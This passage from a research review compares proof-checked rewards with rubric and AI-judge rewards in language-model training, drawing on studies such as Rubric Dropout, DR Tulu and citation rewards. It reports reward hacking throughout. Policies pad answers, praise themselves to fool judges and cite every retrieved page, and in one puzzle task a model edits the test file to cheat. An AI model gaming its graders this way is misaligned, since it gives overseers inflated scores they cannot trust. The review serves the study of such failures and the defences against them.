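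This evidence is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on a rebalanced rubric to see whether the problem went away. The rubric-free judges were also told to mark down padding and watch especially for false claims, so the result depends partly on how much those faults should count. But the same policy's answers to HealthBench questions fit the explanation. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things to avoid, and on those questions the rubric-free judges' overall score fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original questions.

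### What a rubric score certifies

A rubric score shows that a particular judge found the listed points in an answer. It doesn't guarantee that the points are there, that the list covers what matters, or that any single answer is right.

A judge can err on each criterion, so the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of criteria. If a judge has a 92% chance of agreeing with a stronger panel on each of 12 criteria, and its errors are independent, it matches the panel on all 12 with probability 0.92^12, or about 37%. At 83% agreement per criterion, the figure is 11%. Averaging scores over many answers partly cancels these errors, so rubric scores are more useful for comparing models than for checking the answer that one patient receives.

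### How accurate does the judge have to be?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion about weak judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using 12 judges. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then each scored the trained Qwen3 models, and the researchers averaged the scores.

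The table shows some of their results for the eight-billion-parameter model on the hard part of HealthBench.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judges | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82% | 31% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 34% |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 32% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 8% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 29% |
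| LFM2 24B | 52% | 21% |

Gemma 4 26B was on average within one point of the best judge across all three fields. It costs about $0.45 to mark 1,000 answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $133 with the more careful procedure used for the final scores. Plesner and colleagues didn't train any policy with the reference judges because it would have cost too much, so we don't know whether rewards from Opus would have produced a better model. They also chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results.

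Agreement with the reference judges did help identify very bad judges. LFM2 24B, which was right about half the time, ruined the smallest model it trained, whose answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one. But Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges nearly as often as Grok 4.20 and still produced a model far worse than the untrained one, and Plesner and colleagues could not find the reason.

These results are compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' findings because the two groups tested different things. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud's experiments, is one of the inexpensive judges in Plesner's. Its agreement was 92% in Mahmoud's study and 82% in Plesner's, so the percentages from the two studies are not comparable, and a judge with 79% in Plesner's may not be weak. Plesner and colleagues didn't train with GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Mahmoud's policies exploited.

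The length of training also affects how good a weak judge looks. Plesner's HealthBench runs used about 96,000 attempts. Mahmoud's medical runs used about a million, from five passes through 12,519 questions with 16 attempts per question in each pass. At step 50 of Mahmoud's runs, after roughly 105,000 attempts, the policies trained with the weak and strong judges had the same HealthBench score, 24.5%. The gap was about 1 point at step 200 and nearly 4 points at step 450. If the comparison had ended as early as Plesner's, the weak judge would have seemed good enough.

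Both studies used similar reference judges, including Claude Opus 4.6. But Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether each new credit was deserved, and they also had judges compare answers without a rubric. Plesner and colleagues measured only final scores against the rubrics, which can't reveal faults that the rubrics leave out. They say they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking. In their legal and financial runs, answers grew from around 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and the added text could be useful detail or padding.

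Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, provide evidence that the choice of policy doesn't explain the difference. They trained Qwen3-8B, one of Plesner's models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade its answers every 20 steps. On the hard part of HealthBench, Claude's score for the policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score had fallen 22 points from its peak by step 600.

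*Judging the Judges* (2026) also finds that changing the judge meaningfully affects the trained policy even when the rubric stays the same. A cheap judge with reasonable agreement can therefore be good enough for a short run, but a longer run gives the policy more time to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Researchers need an independent check to know when to stop.

### Hiding random criteria

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time. The method scores all attempts at the same question on the same reduced rubric, because GRPO compares them with one another.

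The table shows the average score from Claude late in training, between steps 400 and 600. The medical test is the hard part of HealthBench, and the science test is ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics.

| Model | Medicine: none hidden | 30% hidden | 50% hidden | Science: none hidden | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
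| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains reach 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none, probably because the remaining ones no longer covered every aspect of quality. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts, also did worse than no remedy (27.0 against 28.2). Yang and colleagues suspect that the extra weight puts more pressure on the criteria the policy is already learning to game.

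Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria together, which improved scores further for every model size in both fields.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it, and it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. With half the criteria hidden, the 8B science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were about equal, so stopping training at the peak would have worked nearly as well. Dropout is most useful when finding the peak is impractical.

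### Criteria aimed at known tricks

He et al. at Meta saw their policy add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge. They therefore added two criteria to every rubric. The answer must be free of odd artifacts, such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete, with no sentence cut off at the end. They report that the tricks returned when they removed these criteria, but they give only examples and no figures. The 6.7-point gain on their benchmark is for the whole method, not for these two criteria alone.

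That method includes a better judge. They trained Llama 4 Maverick on experts' marks, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the expert on each criterion. Its F1 agreement with experts rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723. They found the trained judge harder to exploit than the original, but again did not measure by how much.

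Added criteria work only against tricks someone has noticed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the policy began exploiting the self-praise bonus in the instruction-following task after 478 steps, so a shorter trial run would not have shown that a criterion against it was needed.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

Several groups update the rubric as the model trains. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, compares the model's attempts and writes new criteria based on their differences. When the model began answering some questions with irrelevant Python code, the method added criteria against such answers, and they became less common than under a fixed rubric.

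A fixed rubric can also become too easy. If every attempt meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and has no effect on GRPO's advantages. *RARE* (2026) replaces such criteria with checks for the remaining differences between answers, keeping the number of criteria and their maximum points fixed so that the reward stays on the same scale. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) decides when to update the rubric based on how well the reward still separates attempts, and reports more specific criteria and fewer groups in which the advantages vanish. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric writer alongside the policy and reports better results than fixed rubrics and earlier methods that change the rubric, on both familiar and new kinds of tasks.

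A changing rubric makes progress harder to measure, because a score of 0.7 late in training may reflect a harder rubric than the same score at the start. So researchers still need a fixed test with an independent judge.

### Writing a better rubric before training

A bad rubric can make an AI judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark for AI judges. It chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% (below chance) with a rubric that a model wrote from the question alone, and 73.3% with their refined rubrics.

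To refine a rubric, they start from eight sample answers and a model's first list of criteria:

1. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, since a criterion that most answers meet doesn't separate them.
2. The program discards any criterion that favours a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, and any that repeats an existing one.
3. The process repeats until the program has rejected 15 proposals. By then the average rubric has grown from about 7 criteria to about 20.
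4. The program sets the weights so that a group of closely related criteria doesn't dominate the score.

The second step assumes that the stronger model's answers are usually better, which could remove a criterion for something the stronger model does badly.

*Checking the Checkers* reports other evidence that rubric quality affects training. Policies trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, against 35.9 for policies trained with rubrics written with one. When researchers reversed the criteria, scores fell from 23.4 to 2.9. Leaving some criteria out did much less harm. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubric defects before training and presents this as a complement to Rubric Dropout, which acts during training.

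Shen and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the refined rubrics. On the hard part of HealthBench, its scores rose by 16.0 points for instruction following, 12.5 for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy. Completeness also rose in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, but factual correctness fell when judges did not use the rubric. Shen and colleagues scored their trained models only against rubrics, so their results do not show whether a reader without one would prefer the new answers.

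## How do formally checked rewards compare with rewards for open-ended tasks?

A formal checker almost never rewards a wrong answer, but it needs a formal specification. Rubrics can score almost any written answer, but a model can raise its score without improving its answers. Dense formal rewards and learned verifiers fall in between. The entries below come from separate experiments with different models and tasks, so they show differences in kind, not exact rankings.

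| | Pass-or-fail formal reward | Dense formal reward | Learned verifier | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting a wrong answer | Near zero for the statement as written | The same for full acceptance, but partial credit guarantees nothing | Known only from samples, and can rise during training | Substantial: before training, judges wrongly credited 5% to 20% of criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' tests |
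| What a failed attempt teaches | Nothing, if the whole group fails | How many proof obligations it met | A grade, sometimes with a list of errors | Which criteria it missed |
| Cost per check | Computing time, with no model involved | More computing time, for hidden probes and audits | At least one model call, and up to 64 per proof in DeepSeekMath-V2 | From $0.45 to $133 per 1,000 answers in Plesner and colleagues' study |
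| Range of tasks | Mathematics and programs with a formal specification | The same, if the checker reports separate failures | Proofs in ordinary language and questions with known answers | Almost any written answer |
| Typical way of being gamed | Weak specifications and hidden assumptions | The same, plus settling for partial credit | Subtle errors that the verifier misses | Padding, self-praise and vague statements that the judge accepts |

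### Hard to earn or easy to fake

Formally checked rewards are harder to earn and harder to fake than rewards for open-ended tasks. This is because a proof checker accepts only a complete proof, while a judge gives credit for each part of an answer that looks right.

On hard tasks, a rubric gives a model a training signal more often than a proof checker does. If a model proves a theorem 1% of the time, about 92% of GRPO groups of eight attempts contain no success and give no training signal. With a rubric of 12 equally weighted criteria, if each answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each one, all eight answers get the same score only about once in 90,000 groups. Real criteria overlap, which makes ties more common, but a rubric seldom leaves a model without any signal until the model meets nearly all the criteria.

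The same generosity makes a rubric easy to fake. To fake a formal reward, a model has to find a specific flaw, such as a forbidden construct that the audit doesn't list, and the trick stops working once someone adds the construct to the list. A rubric judge can be too lenient in many ways, and most tricks take little skill. Wang and colleagues planted known flaws in a judge and asked an untrained four-billion-parameter model to produce each rewarded feature on request. It succeeded 100% of the time with the favoured words, 95% with self-praise and 66% with a strict format. In training, once the model began to exploit a flaw, the trick usually became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. The strict format was the only exception.

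The difference between formally checked rewards and rewards for open-ended tasks depends on the quality of the specification and the judge. Tan's weak Dafny specifications were easy to game even though a formal verifier checked every program. For open-ended tasks, a stronger judge reduces rubric exploitation but doesn't eliminate it.

### What an answer needs before a program can certify it

A certificate needs a statement fixed before the model answers, a check that takes less work than finding the answer, and soundness, meaning that the check rejects wrong answers. Finding a greatest common divisor meets all three requirements. Most open-ended tasks fail at least one, and which one varies by task.

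For an essay on whether Europe could have avoided the First World War, nobody can write down a statement whose truth would make the essay good, and two excellent essays can reach opposite conclusions. Soundness is also undefined, because there is no definition of a wrong answer. A program can still check small parts of the essay, such as its length or whether its quotations match their sources.

Medical answers often rest on a claim that is either true or false, such as that a drug interacts dangerously with a blood thinner. But the evidence comes from clinical trials, which a reader can't rerun, so a quick check has to rely on a guideline. If the guideline is wrong, the check will accept wrong answers that agree with it. The right advice may also depend on facts about the patient that the question leaves out. Arithmetic is easier to check. For example, if a guideline allows 15 mg per kilogram,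 a program can confirm that 300 mg is within the limit for a child who weighs 20 kilograms.

A business plan can make a precise claim, such as a profit within three years, but checking it takes three years and the investors' money. Even then, a good plan can fail or a bad one succeed through luck. A program can confirm that 1,000 customers paying $40 each, with costs of $35,000, produce a profit of $5,000, but not that 1,000 customers will come.

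In each of these tasks, a program can certify that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people have to decide whether to accept the premises. Researchers have certified parts of open-ended answers this way, using quotations, logical formulas or proofs about simplified programs.

### Quotations as partial certificates

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind built at DeepMind. The 280-billion-parameter model answers a question and quotes a web page in support. For a question about the television series Scooby-Doo, it answers "A Great Dane dog" and quotes a sentence that describes the dog. When the model writes a quotation, the system allows only text that appears in the retrieved page, so the quotation is always exact.

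Checking that a page contains the quoted words does not show whether they support the answer. Menick and colleagues therefore had human raters judge whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to show that all of it was true. They trained a reward model on the raters' preferences and rewarded GopherCite for scoring well with it. The raters found 80% of its answers to factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to questions that asked for an explanation. When GopherCite declined to answer the third of the questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

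A supported answer can still be false, because the source can be wrong or the quotation misleading. Menick and colleagues found that their model sometimes chose misleading evidence on adversarial questions, and they concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

For newer research agents, which search the web over many steps, a judge model usually replaces the raters. The judge's standard can be loose. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a statement counts as partially supported even if a small part of it contradicts the source. Support makes up 60% of the citation reward and formatting makes up the other 40%, so a model can earn that 40% with well-formatted citations that support nothing.

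Agents have also gamed citation rewards by citing every page they retrieve, so that the right page is always included. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "citation hacking" and penalizes irrelevant citations. Agents have also copied sources word for word, which makes every statement match its citation. The training method in *DR Tulu* can add criteria against such copying. *DR Tulu* also continued one training run with and without a separate citation reward and got similar results, so the evolving rubrics seem to have produced most of the gains.

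Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, give the clearest evidence that a citation reward can help. They train agents on questions that take several steps to answer, such as "Who composed the opera that opened the Venetian theatre that burned down in 1996?" Before training, a model splits each question into separate facts about the hidden names, here the theatre, the opera and the composer. A fact earns credit only if it passes three tests:

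1. The final answer names the people, places or things involved.
2. The cited pages support the fact.
3. Other supported facts link it to the final answer.

The third test stops the agent from getting credit for a fact about an unrelated theatre. When Zhang and colleagues removed the test, the agents learned to collect credit for unrelated facts, and a four-billion-parameter agent's score on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

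The reward combines the final answer with these facts:

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (share of facts credited / highest share in the group)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however good its citations. Giving citation credit to wrong answers too lowered the score to 13.3%, because well-cited wrong answers could end up with rewards above the group's average. By contrast, *To Answer or to Abstain* weights citation coverage more heavily than the final answer, in a ratio of 3 to 2.

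The table shows what happened to a 30-billion-parameter agent on a subset of BrowseComp questions, each with about 10 facts on average.

| Training | Pages cited | Facts supported | Facts supported and linked to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Then reward for the final answer | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Then reward for the answer and citations | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Rewarding only the answer made the agent worse at supporting it. It learned to guess from the last few steps of a question without checking the rest. The citation reward reversed this, but the figures are estimates because a language model judges which facts are supported.

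A pass-or-fail reward is also possible when the task is only to find the source a passage needs. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hid a citation in a scientific passage and had a four-billion-parameter model search for the missing paper. The reward was 1 if the model chose the cited paper and 0 otherwise. Training on just 350 passages raised accuracy on 299 new ones from 49.4% to 59.8%. The model can choose only from papers that its search found in an index, so it can't invent a reference. But the check doesn't test whether the paper supports the passage, and it rejects other papers that would have served equally well.

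### Reasoning translated for a solver

Quotations support the facts in an answer. A solver can check the reasoning that connects them if a model first translates the question into logical formulas. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this with Z3, the solver that Dafny also uses.

Suppose a model is given the premises that only members may enter a club and that Ana may enter, and is asked whether Ana is a member. The model writes the two premises as formulas, and Z3 confirms that both can be true together. This check is needed because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. The model then adds the formula "Ana is not a member". Z3 finds that the three formulas can't all be true, so Ana must be a member.

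Now suppose the question says instead that Ana is a member and asks whether she may enter. The answer doesn't follow from the premises, since the club may have other rules. But a model could easily mistranslate "only members may enter" as "all members may enter", and Z3 would then produce a valid proof from a wrong premise that Ana may enter.

Ganguly and colleagues used Z3 to help select training examples, not as a live reward. A teacher model made several attempts at each problem, and a program kept those that reached the right answer and whose formulas ran in Z3, drew on the question and weren't trivial. Smaller models learned to imitate these attempts, then to prefer them to attempts with wrong answers or weaker formulas.

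Across 37 benchmarks, the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter model rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. On 180 held-out problems, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 65.7% to 86.9%. These gains don't show that the translations became faithful, because the scores count only final answers, and many of the questions are multiple-choice. In a separate test, removing the checks that formulas were relevant and non-trivial only slightly lowered the share of problems solved in all four attempts, from 40.9% to 40.3%.

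Ganguly and colleagues accept this limit and write that "No automatic check can certify meaning preservation". No algorithm can even decide, in general, whether two formulas in first-order logic are equivalent. A person can compare a few short premises with the original question, but that becomes slow for a long contract or medical history.

### A proof beside the real change

In software, too, the formal object can differ from the real one. In Ma and colleagues' SWE-Proof experiment, the proof covers a Nagini program, and nothing connects that program to the repair of the real Python project. Before this stage of training, the model had an accepted proof for 76.1% of held-out issues but a working repair for only 59.6%. So on at least 16.5% of the issues, the verifier accepted the proof even though the repair failed the project's tests.

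With the frozen proof specialist, the share of working repairs rose to 72.5%, with a trend of about 0.29 percentage points per training step. Without it, the share went from 62.4% to 68.8%, and the trend was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.67). These percentages are consistent with a set of 109 issues, which would mean the best results were 79 repairs with the specialist and 75 without. The difference in trends is better evidence for the specialist than the four-repair gap.

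The experiment can't show how much the proofs helped the repairs, because training also rewarded results on the project's hidden tests. A repair earned credit for the failing tests it fixed, lost credit for the passing tests it broke, and got a bonus if it did everything right. This reward alone could have raised the share of working repairs, and both runs required a proof, so there was no run with only the test reward for comparison.

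### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

Some skill carries over to similar tasks. Ma and colleagues tested their Dafny-trained model on HumanEval-Verus, a set of programming problems in Rust with a verifier called Verus. Although the training included neither Rust nor Verus, the share of problems for which the model wrote a verified program rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. This gain of 19.4 points was most of the 24.5-point gain on the same kind of problems in Dafny, but the model still failed on nearly two thirds of the Rust problems. When the model had to supply only the proof annotations for an existing program, its success rate rose much less, from 9.5% to 13.1%.

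*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same four-billion-parameter base model several times, with 5,000 prompts each time, and changed only the prompts and the reward. For mathematics, a checker compared the model's answers with stored ones. For conversation, which has no such checker, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole response. The table gives scores on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and two tests of open-ended conversation, in which a judge model compares the trained model's responses with another model's.

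| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with the reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation with the reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics with a checker, then conversation with the reward model | 83.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 80.3 |

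Training on checked mathematics greatly improved conversational ability, but training on conversation improved it far more. More checkable data didn't close the gap, as a model that other researchers trained on 46 times as many questions with stored answers scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

Conversation training worked surprisingly well for mathematics, coming within a point of training with the checker on MATH500 without using any stored answers. Training with the checker did better on a harder competition exam, scoring 14.3% against 11.7%. Much of the gain probably came from drawing out abilities the untrained model already had, since 1,000 conversation prompts were enough to raise the MATH500 score to 76.4. These short runs are therefore weak evidence about long ones such as AlphaProof's, where the model has to discover proofs it could not find before.

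The conversation scores also depend on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced it with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, although the ranking stayed the same. A judge can also miss a decline in instruction following. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with the planted self-praise flaw, a model's score on a strict test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while its judged score on Arena-Hard went from 10.3 to 10.5.

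Research agents show a similar pattern. *DR Tulu* reports that two agents trained on short questions with checkable answers averaged only 10.3 and 14.9 on four benchmarks of long reports. An untrained model of similar size, using DR Tulu's search tools, scored 31.9. The short-question agents didn't write citations, which lowered their scores on one benchmark. DR Tulu's own score rose from 53.9 to 65.6 after training with rubrics on long questions, and its average on short questions rose from 58.0 to 61.3. Training on short questions can help with reports if the reward also covers evidence. Zhang and colleagues' larger agent scored 37.5 on a report-writing benchmark before reinforcement learning, 39.3 after training on answers alone and 42.0 after training on answers and citations.

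Some researchers make open-ended tasks more like checkable ones. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns them into multiple-choice questions so that a program can check the model's choice. The check is exact, but it rewards recognizing a good answer rather than writing one, and someone still has to decide which answer is good. Other researchers train models to compare an answer with a reference, but *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) notes that such work used answers of only about ten words.

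### Adding human examples to a checkable reward

A passing result can also be one that nobody wants. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, describe bug fixes that pass every test but replace the whole program. They therefore multiply the checker's reward by a score from a second model, the discriminator, which learns to tell the policy's outputs from a set of examples:

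reward = (1 if the output passes, otherwise 0) × (probability that the output is one of the examples)

The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so a habit that becomes too common earns a lower reward. If half of the policy's stories have an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones, a perfect discriminator that sees only the tone gives an ominous story a score of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and any other story 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64.

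Damani and colleagues tested this on three tasks:

- **Bug fixing.** The share of correct fixes rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as those of human programmers. Training with tests alone reached similar accuracy but rewrote the programs, although the prompt told the model not to.
- **Story writing.** The share of stories that a judge preferred to human ones rose from 2% to 22%. Without the discriminator the share was slightly higher, but more than half the stories were ominous. The "checker" here was itself a judge model.
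- **Arithmetic puzzles.** The model could cheat by editing the file that tested its solution. With the test result alone as the reward, it cheated more than 96% of the time. The discriminator cut this to 1%, and the share of puzzles it really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

The puzzle result is encouraging because the method worked even though 10% of the examples contained cheating. But another model, o4-mini, had written those examples, and the cheating was easy to spot in the output. The discriminator is a learned verifier, so it reduces the reward for cheating but does not certify that an answer is honest. On the bug fixes and puzzles, an answer still had to pass the tests to earn any reward.

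### Does progress follow verifiability?

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has argued that AI advances fastest where a program can check the results. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his rule that the easier a task's result is to check, the easier the task is to automate. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

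The results in mathematics fit this view. Systems now solve nearly every problem in PutnamBench, and the Lean and Mathlib communities have certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. Open-ended tasks have produced no comparable results. Even after training, Damani and colleagues' model wrote stories that lost to human ones in most comparisons.

Karpathy's own example is weaker evidence. He contrasts OpenAI's free voice assistant, which gets simple questions wrong, with its paid coding agent, which can restructure a large code base in an hour. But he also says that the free products run on outdated models, so part of the difference comes from the age of the models.

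Models have also improved on open-ended tasks. DR Tulu, with eight billion parameters, averages 65.6 on long reports, about the same as the 64.9 of OpenAI's much more expensive research agent. Yin and colleagues also show that a model can improve on checkable tasks without a reward from a checker, at least in a short training run.

Besides speeding up progress, verifiability may make it easier to see. Anyone can run Lean on a proof of an old conjecture, but no such test shows that one essay is better than another, and judges often disagree. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the earlier model when they didn't. Judges' scores can exaggerate progress by rewarding padding, or hide it by not measuring what improved. The evidence that AI has advanced quickly on checkable tasks is therefore much stronger than the evidence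 about how far it lags on other tasks.
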